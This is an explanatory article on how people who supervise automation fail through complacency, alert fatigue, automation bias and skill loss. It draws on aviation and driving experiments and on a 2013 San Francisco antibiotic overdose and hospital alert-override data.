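# Complacency, alert fatigue and loss of skill in people who supervise automated systems: medicine, aviation and self-driving cars

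## The task of supervising an automated system, and how it fails

Supervising an automated system means watching a machine do a job and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots supervise an autopilot for most of a flight. Drivers supervise a car that steers itself along a motorway, and doctors supervise software that marks suspicious patches on a scan or warns about a prescription. Whoever built or bought the machine relies on the supervisor to catch its errors, but supervisors often miss them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have names for the ways this happens, but the names overlap and authors define them differently. This matters because different failures need different remedies. A pilot who has stopped looking at the instruments needs different help from one who looks at them but believes the computer instead.

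### Five steps

The supervisor watches the system, notices a fault, understands it, decides what to do and acts, and a failure at any step undermines the ones after it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe nearly the same sequence as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors again to see what the intervention changed. In one of their examples, a radiologist reads head scans with software that highlights possible bleeding. She looks through the scan and the software's marks, sees that the software missed a bleed, judges that the error puts the patient at risk, decides to overrule the software and changes the report.

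Supervision can fail through no fault of the supervisor. She needs to receive signs of trouble in time and in a form she can understand, and she needs the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to prevent it.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

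A smoke alarm, like any detector, can give four results. Sounding during a fire is a hit, and staying silent during one is a miss. Sounding over burnt toast is a false alarm, and staying silent when nothing is burning is a correct rejection. These terms come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise.

Making the alarm more sensitive turns some misses into hits but also turns some correct rejections into false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold has to weigh misses against false alarms. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. On a railway, failing to detect a person on the track may lead to a death, while mistaking an object for a person may, as *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out, cause only some unnecessary braking and a delay.

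The positive predictive value of an alarm is the share of its alerts that are true. A smoke alarm that sounds twenty times in a year, once for a real fire, has a positive predictive value of 5 per cent, even if it never misses a fire. Fires are so rare that even a few false alarms outnumber the true ones, and the same arithmetic applies to warnings in hospitals.

The supervisor also acts as a detector, looking for the machine's mistakes. She scores a hit when she catches a mistake, a miss when she lets one through, a false alarm when she overrules a machine that was right, and a correct rejection when she leaves a correct machine alone. Her results are easy to confuse with the machine's. If a smoke alarm stays silent in a real fire but the cook smells smoke, the alarm has a miss and the cook has a hit.

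*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) distinguishes search errors, in which a person's eyes never land on the target, from recognition errors, in which the person looks at the target but doesn't notice it. A supervisor of an automated system can likewise miss a problem by not watching, or by watching without noticing it.

### Failures of watching and noticing

People who watch for something rare get worse at spotting it the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it also affects people who don't supervise automation, such as a guard watching security cameras. Automation complacency, which has a different cause, means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, usually after a long run of correct operation. A well-rested supervisor can be complacent in the first minute of a shift if the last five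 hundred shifts were uneventful.

Checking takes time from other work, and people should check a very reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. Less checking becomes complacency only when it falls below what the likelihood and severity of a failure warrant. That level is hard to determine in an airliner or a hospital ward, which is one reason researchers studied the question in the laboratory, where they could set the failure rate.

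Alert fatigue can look like complacency from outside, because in both cases someone fails to respond to a real problem, but the causes are opposite. A complacent supervisor has seen too few failures, whereas a person with alert fatigue has received so many false or unimportant warnings that they respond less and less to any of them. When the warnings are sounds from bedside monitors, this is usually called alarm fatigue. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds in one hospital produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because an extra warning may rouse a complacent supervisor but makes things a little worse for a nurse who already hears hundreds.

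Alert fatigue can lead people to miss an alert or to dismiss it too quickly. A nurse may no longer notice a constant sound, while a doctor may see an alert on the screen and dismiss it in half a second. Dismissing an alert and carrying on with the action it warned against is called an override. An override need not be a mistake, and AHRQ acknowledges that clinicians should ignore most of the alerts they get. A high override rate therefore does not by itself prove that doctors are tired of alerts, since they may be right to dismiss bad ones. The harm comes when the habit of dismissing alerts spreads to the few that warn of serious injury.

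### Failures of understanding

Most automated systems have several settings, or modes. Mode confusion means believing that the automation is doing one thing when its settings have it doing another. For example, a driver who sees everything on the road may still expect her cruise control to slow for the lorry ahead when she has switched on the version that only holds a speed.

Being out of the loop is a broader failure, in which a supervisor no longer follows what the system and its surroundings are doing, and so takes over late or wrongly. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the phrase's earliest uses in a 1972 US patent for automated aircraft control, which did not define it. When specialists from Europe, North America and Japan met to define it for driving, they found that they disagreed on what "the loop" was. Some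 authors consider drivers out of the loop as soon as their hands and feet leave the controls, while others do so only when drivers stop monitoring the car and the traffic.

Merat and colleagues classify drivers as in, on or out of the loop, based on both physical control and monitoring. A supervisor's hands are off the controls by design, so her monitoring is what matters. She becomes dangerous when she loses track of the situation, because she needs time to understand it again.

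### Failures of deciding

Automation bias means giving an automated system's advice more weight than the other available evidence supports. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two errors it usually causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the system.

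Researchers have trouble separating automation bias from complacency. Complacency concerns how often a person checks the system, and it can go on for years without an accident. Automation bias concerns how much weight the person gives the machine's advice relative to other information. This distinction is hard to apply to omission errors, such as when a pilot fails to correct a slow drift in altitude because no warning came. She may have checked too little, or she may have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that all was well.

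*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) links missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias, so the pilot's case would be one of complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias. It concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

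Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They think the weak form resembles complacency, which seems right, since in both the person has not looked. Telling someone with the strong form to check more often will not help, because she has already looked and gives the machine's output more weight than what she can see.

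Either form of automation bias requires contrary evidence that the person could access. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing on the panel contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors by people whose workload was unreasonable, which matters when an investigator blames an operator for trusting a machine.

### Failures of acting

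Skill loss, which clinical papers call deskilling, is the decline of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. The supervisor may still know what to do but no longer be able to do it well. People confuse skill loss with being out of the loop because both can lead to a clumsy takeover, but skill loss develops much more slowly and takes longer to reverse. A driver can lose track of the traffic within minutes and catch up by watching the road for a while. Studying the instruments will not restore the skill of a pilot who has hardly flown by hand for two years.

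Skill loss can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the machine does the work as long as it runs well. Detecting the loss requires measuring how people perform without the machine. For endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, a convenient measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth.

### The levels of driving automation

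Engineers and regulators describe a driver's share of the work using the levels, from 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, shows who drives and who monitors at each level. At Level 0 the car provides only warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 it continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must still watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives and the driver may look away until a signal tells her to take over. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. A Level 2 driver must therefore perform all five steps of supervision. A Level 3 driver may skip the watching, but must understand, decide and act at short notice when the signal comes. Many cars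 have a driver monitoring system, which estimates whether the driver is paying attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel or by using a camera aimed at the face and eyes.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of why a competent person would fail in so many ways at a job that looks easy. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from the cockpit. In five pages, she reasons from what psychologists and engineers had already found out about skill, memory and attention, and reports no experiment of her own.

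She begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he cannot think how to automate, whether or not they suit a person. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

Automation leaves the hard cases to the operator. If the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, and ordinary actions may not control it. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

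But the routine work also kept the operator in practice. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the feel for how far to move a control and when. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. He then cannot easily tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or his own clumsiness. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

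The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants, she noted, might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this, so he has to decide with minimal information.

Bainbridge argued that people cannot monitor a system carefully enough to close these gaps. Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Also, if the plant's owners installed a computer because it makes decisions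 faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check those decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

She herself gave several conditions on this conclusion. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down so that nobody has to take over. An aircraft in flight cannot do this. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice during normal work. Elsewhere, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

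The half-hour limit looks like the premise most open to challenge. She stated it as an absolute limit, based on studies of very dull displays, but a busy road gives a driver more to look at than a steady dial gives a plant operator. The general worry has lasted, though. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persist, and Gaube and colleagues still describe long passive monitoring as work for which people are poorly suited. The premise about skill predicts a decline but gives no rate, so researchers have to measure in each profession how fast pilots or doctors lose an ability and which parts of it go first.

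## Laboratory experiments on complacency

Bainbridge did not settle how quickly a supervisor stops watching or what causes it. In a laboratory, experimenters can show every participant the same failures and remove the automation to see how people manage without it.

### Steady automation and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They performed a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine detected system malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

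The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others.

The damage therefore came from the machine's constancy. This doesn't fit the simple idea that people relax because they have good reason to trust a machine, since a routine that misses malfunctions at a steady rate gives them little reason to trust it. Plausibly, people form an estimate of the machine early on and then stop revising it, unless its behaviour keeps changing. Complacency in an airline pilot may build up over years of uneventful flights, but here something like it appeared within a single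 session.

When the experimenters had people monitor the system with nothing else to do, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see. The vigilance decrement does not explain the result either, because half an hour of dull watching should have hurt these people at least as much as the busy ones. Only the poor performers had both other work competing for their attention and automation that behaved the same way throughout. Sessions of 30 minutes cannot show what happens in the seventh hour of a flight, when ordinary vigilance may well fail too.

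### Missing prompts and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same task without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. Their most demanding job was to use a joystick to keep a drifting circle lined up with a symbol. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another when the needle on any of a set of gauges entered a red zone. Over the eight flights, 100 such events required a response.

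Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six events, where students could make omission errors, and gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted on the other six, where they could make commission errors.

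| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the unaided students' total.)

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. Both groups had the same gauges and joystick, so the difference must come from the aid. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses makes it 59.) The aided students made even more commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

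Across all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. Skitka and colleagues' summary, that the students without an aid outperformed the others, is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that gap as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. The aided students got about eleven more events right where the aid was right, and about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. They were therefore better off with the aid if every error did the same harm, but not if an error made when the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary one. It is easy to imagine a difference that large in a cockpit or a hospital.

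The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they guessed about 81 per cent, and their estimate of the accuracy of its instructions was too low by a similar margin. They said they distrusted the aid, but they relied on it anyway. Their answers to a questionnaire at the end hint at why. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, but this proves little, because students who caught the aid's mistakes would naturally remember more of them.

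In a further experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot helped watch the displays while also solving multiplication problems. During training, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, a second that they had to, and a third what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

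Neither the second crew member nor the word on the screen made a difference to either type of error. Telling people that they must check did not significantly help. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students given the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to be suspicious of, but when the aid gives no alert, she has to keep looking on her own initiative.

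### Recovering after the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what supervisors do after they notice a failure. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules, and then made the program fail. Participants took longer to decide after the failure when they had poor situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what it implies. How much situation awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program worked.

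Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why a person might lose track of the situation, including complacency, poor vigilance and changes in the system's feedback. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. On this account, people can approve a route without understanding it as well as they would if they had worked it out themselves. A supervisor might therefore check the display as often as she should and still be slow to take over.

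Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give an example in which automation hid the problem. A Boeing 747 was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific, but the pilot did not know because the autopilot was compensating with the rudder. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Closer monitoring might have caught the failure, but the autopilot had removed the most obvious sign of it, the aircraft pulling to one side.

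*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) points out that designers traditionally gave each task either to the person or to the machine. Kaber and Endsley tested whether sharing the work would keep people involved. They split control into four parts (monitoring the situation, generating possible plans, selecting one and carrying it out) and defined ten levels of automation by how the person and the machine divided these parts. Thirty students played a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students had to eliminate boxes before they reached the centre, and needed a strategy because they could not eliminate them all.

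The students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer carried out the plan. They did worse when the computer also helped generate strategies, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to overload. They let the most boxes through when they had no automation. Performance therefore did not improve steadily with more automation, even while the automation was working, and the students benefited more from help carrying out decisions than from help making them.

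Wickens and colleagues compared two ways an automated aid can fail. In their simulation of an industrial process, participants had several trials with a perfect aid, which then, without warning, either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while those given a wrong diagnosis lost much more accuracy. A machine that fails visibly is easier to supervise because its users know they must now think for themselves.

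Some older evidence points the other way. *Lessons Lost Is Something Wrong Failure Detection Research*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no visibility, while the experimenters varied which parts of the flying were automated. The pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis (a direction of movement) when they were controlling that axis by hand, and the only failures they missed were on axes they were controlling by hand.

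This conflicts with the view that people notice trouble sooner when they are in control, but both could be right. A pilot who is steering makes constant corrections and may correct for a fault without noticing it. A landing is also short and tense, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only after about 20 minutes. Professional pilots in a simulator probably expect something to break. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on hands-on control alone.

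Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. They found that with more automation, people generally performed better in routine operation and worse when the automation failed. Skitka's students showed the same trade-off on a small scale. A trial in which nothing goes wrong will therefore make a new system look better than it is, because the trial measures only the gain in routine performance.

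### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, tries to explain these results together. Its central idea is that people have limited attention to divide among several tasks. Operators attend to manual tasks because neglecting them soon causes visible errors, as when a joystick left alone drifts off target. They give whatever attention remains to the automated task, as long as it seems to be running well. This explains the single-task result of 1993, and the review concludes that complacency generally appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

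According to the review, automation bias also depends on attention. A person who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge that contradicts it, or may have looked without taking in the reading. Either can happen to someone who does not believe the machine is infallible, which fits the students who doubted the aid but obeyed it. Attention cannot explain why someone who has read and understood the gauge still follows the machine. That is a problem of judgment, the strong form of bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

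If limited attention causes complacency, skill should offer little protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded the same about automation bias in experts, and later experiments on doctors have added to the evidence. Experience may even hurt in some cases, since Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots more susceptible to omission errors. Practice with a machine that works also encourages complacency, because an operator who looks less often and finds nothing wrong gets no sign that she has looked too little.

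According to the review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is accurate, but students made about a third fewer commission errors when Skitka explained the errors to them, and a reduction of that size would be useful to hospitals and airlines. They would need to check whether it lasts, because her students flew immediately after the training.

In the review's model, complacency and bias arise from the person, the situation and the automation together. People differ in their potential for complacency, and MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) mentions a scale that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed in the early 1990s to measure it. The 1993 experiments suggest that an employer who used such a scale to screen people would miss much of the problem, since changing the task was enough to change how well people watched.

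### Rare targets

Reliable automation also makes the problems a supervisor looks for rare, and people are bad at finding rare things even when no machine is involved. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) had people look for hazards in road scenes with no automation to help them. The viewers missed hazards more often when few of the scenes contained one, because they had got used to scenes without hazards.

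In Skitka's experiment, some of the omission errors by students with a computer aid may have come from the rarity of unannounced events rather than from deference to the computer. These students had only six unannounced events to find in about 67 minutes, or one every eleven minutes, while students without the aid had to find 100 events, or one every 40 seconds. Separating the two causes would require an unaided group that also met an event only every eleven minutes.

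The distinction matters less to designers than to psychologists. Whichever cause is at work, a supervisor will probably be less likely to catch any given failure as the automation improves and failures become rarer. Total harm can still fall if the failures become rarer faster than the supervisor gets worse at catching them.

### Is complacency a valid concept?

One definition that MITRE reproduces says complacency rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Under this definition, supervisors who assume a system is working are complacent only if the assumption is unjustified. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that it can be rational to check a reliable system rarely. Even a supervisor who checks each thing exactly as often as its risk warrants will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, so a missed fault does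 not prove complacency.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this goes. Suppose that a machine develops a fault once in 1,000 hours on average, that a check costs £1 of the supervisor's time and always reveals a fault, and that an undetected fault costs £500 an hour. If she checks every T hours, her checks cost 1/T pounds an hour. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours and costs 250T pounds. At one fault per 1,000 hours, that comes to 0.25T pounds an hour. The total cost per hour is

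1/T + 0.25T,

which is lowest when T = 2. She should check every two hours, at a total cost of £1 an hour. In general, if a check costs c, faults arrive at a rate of λ per hour and a missed fault costs h per hour, the best interval is √(2c/λh).

If the machine is a hundred times more reliable, with one fault in 100,000 hours, the best interval rises to 20 hours and the total cost falls to 10 pence an hour. But each fault now lasts ten hours on average instead of one, and does £5,000 of damage instead of £500. After a fault, an investigator will find that the supervisor had not checked the machine for most of a day and may well call her complacent, although no other schedule would have been better. If an undetected fault costs £50,000 an hour, however, the best interval is two hours again, and a supervisor who checks every 20 hours is complacent.

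So a charge of complacency needs evidence of how often the person checked and a defensible figure for how often they should have. The classic experiments mostly measured the failures that people missed. Skitka's students took part for course credit and weren't told how much missing a gauge mattered compared with letting the joystick wander, so nobody can calculate how often they should have looked. Their commission errors, in which they followed wrong instructions, are harder to defend as rational. Each wrong instruction referred to something specific that they could have checked by looking at the gauges or the map, and they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. Researchers can get closer to what Moray and Inagaki ask for by recording where people look, as studies of drivers' glances do.

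The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a broader objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that "complacency" relabels the error without explaining it. A crew is said to have missed a warning because they were complacent, but the only evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the warning. Such an explanation fits any accident, so it can never be proved wrong. Investigators who accept it may also stop before asking what the displays showed or what else the crew had to do.

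In a 2008 reply, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended such concepts, including situation awareness and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can distinguish these states from the performance they are meant to explain, that many experiments support the concepts, and that the concepts help to predict errors and choose remedies.

The reply seems at least partly right for laboratory work. The 1993 experiments led to a testable claim that people detect failures less well when the automation's reliability is constant and they have other tasks to do, but detect them well when monitoring is their only task. Nobody could have predicted those conditions from a mere label. But the experiments inferred complacency from missed failures, so they remain open to part of Dekker and Hollnagel's charge until someone also measures how people check the automation.

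The objection is much stronger for accident reports, because usually nobody measured the crew's monitoring before the crash. MITRE cites a writer whose example of pilots relying too much on automation is the Air Inter Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. In this account, the aircraft was low and slow, with little power and rising ground ahead, and its control system would not let the pilot raise the nose because that would have stalled the aircraft. We cannot tell from this how often the pilots had checked their instruments, or whether a careful crew would have checked them more.

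## An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco and the alerts hospital staff dismiss

Skitka's students mostly missed faults because their computer aid gave them no warning or a wrong instruction. Hospital staff also miss faults that their software has warned them about. In 2013 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a teenage patient about 39 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, after its prescribing software had shown overdose alerts to both a doctor and a pharmacist. Robert Wachter, a physician there, made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. The case is better documented than most accidents because Wachter also reports how many alerts the staff were getting. There is therefore more evidence for alert fatigue than the fact that they dismissed the overdose alerts.

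### From one pill to 39

The patient was a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease who had come in for a colonoscopy. He was due one pill of Septra, an antibiotic he took regularly. According to Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her order to 160 milligrams, which is one pill. The order screen could take a dose in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept whichever unit the last entry had used. Her original order was in milligrams per kilogram, so when she typed 160, the software multiplied it by the boy's weight.

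The order now came to 38.5 pills, which most accounts round to 39. Because each pill held 160 milligrams, the number of pills equaled the boy's weight in kilograms.

The resident got an alert that the order was an overdose and clicked out of it. A pharmacist also got an alert and clicked out, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* A robot then filled the order in place of a pharmacist. The pills reached the ward in sealed, bar-coded packets, as Seegert (2015) reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*.

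The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scan confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She thought the boy might be in a research programme. He didn't object, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

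He swallowed them all. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), the staff discovered the error when he later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

### Which failure happened at which step

The resident's slip was a case of mode confusion. She believed the screen was set to milligrams when it was set to milligrams per kilogram. This happened before anyone had ignored an alert or trusted a machine's advice. A screen that made her choose the unit each time might have prevented the overdose.

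The two dismissals look like alert fatigue. Wachter says that in one month UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists 160,000. Many were trivial, and Seegert reports that the software could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. An alert about a 39-fold overdose therefore looked much like the ones staff dismissed every day.

Fatigue can explain why the staff did not read the alert carefully, but it may not be the whole explanation. The pharmacy had asked for 160 and the resident had typed 160, so both had reason to think they had just fixed the order. In Seegert's account of a talk by Wachter, the staff saw what they expected to see, because the number was right and only the unit was wrong. That expectation can explain why they did not reread the order, and someone who had received no other alert that day might have dismissed this one too.

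The nurse noticed the contrary evidence and followed the computer anyway. This was a commission error through automation bias, in the strong form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. A barcode scan compares the pill in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer, so it can catch the wrong drug but not a wrong order. She took the scan as an independent check on the dose, but it only matched the pill to the resident's mistaken order.

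Wachter told GBH that people defer to the technology because they are so used to it being right more often than they are. The nurse also held back from asking because she was fairly new, the ward was unfamiliar and her superior was busy. Seegert adds that some staff fear looking incompetent if they question an order. Wachter wants hospitals to let anyone who is unsure of a treatment halt it without penalty. That would have helped the nurse more than any change to the alerts, because she already had doubts and needed a way to act on them.

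Wachter says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and he does not conclude that hospitals should go back to paper. Seegert reports that UCSF has since changed the software and its own procedures.

### How often staff override medication alerts

Like the resident and the pharmacist, most clinicians override most alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites a study in which clinicians overrode a median of 87 per cent of alerts about drug interactions, with rates ranging from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, reports that override rates for medication alerts can reach 90 per cent or more. An older study of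 two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that staff overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines that doctors ordered.

Whether these rates are too high depends on how many of the alerts deserved a response. At one academic medical centre described in the December review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later classed 92 per cent of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor there who acted on every important alert and no others would have overridden 92 per cent. An override rate of 87 per cent would have meant that doctors were changing sound prescriptions because of bad alerts.

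Clicking "override" doesn't always mean ignoring the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they gave was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. All three are sensible things to do before changing a prescription, though some doctors may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click.

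Doctors also use information that the alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 37 per cent of cases, a low rate for a medication alert. The rate was 60 per cent among patients who had received such a painkiller before, and the study's counts imply a rate of about 4 per cent (37 of 949) among the rest. The doctors were clearly not dismissing this alert by reflex. They may have reasoned, rightly or wrongly, that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take it again.

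Checking whether an override was right means going through the patient's records. Researchers in the Saudi study assessed 307 of the 4.4 million alerts, too few to reliably estimate the share of appropriate overrides across the two hospitals. They did find that this share varied widely by type of alert. All 40 of the egg-allergy overrides they assessed were appropriate, as were all 16 for G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some drugs destroy red blood cells. They most often judged overrides to be wrong for drug-allergy alerts, where a mistake can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock.

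Drug-allergy alerts are also often false, for example when the record lists an allergy to a drug that the patient has since tolerated. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* says that false alerts make overriding a habit. The December review cites consistent research, in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they got more alerts per patient. This correlation does not prove that the number of alerts caused the inattention, because sicker patients set off more alerts and also leave staff less time.

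Alerts still do some good. According to the January 2026 paper, software of this kind has been associated with reductions in medication errors of up to 81 per cent in hospitals. A hospital that switched off its alerts because staff override most of them would lose whatever part of that benefit comes from the few they act on.

### Alarms at the bedside

Pop-up alerts wait on a screen until somebody clicks, but the monitors beside intensive-care beds sound alarms that everyone nearby hears. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 adult patients at UCSF. The data covered five intensive-care units over 31 days, according to UCSF (2014).

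The figure in AHRQ's primer is based on a count of more than 2.5 million alarms from the monitors. In an interview, *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue*, Barbara Drew said there were 77 beds (the primer gives 66), which works out to about a thousand alarms per bed per day. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

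More than 1.1 million of the alarms were for arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of these against the recorded heart traces and found that nearly 89 per cent were false. They agreed with one another 95 per cent of the time. When asked how she would know to be scared about a patient, a nurse interviewed for Wachter's book said that silence would worry her.

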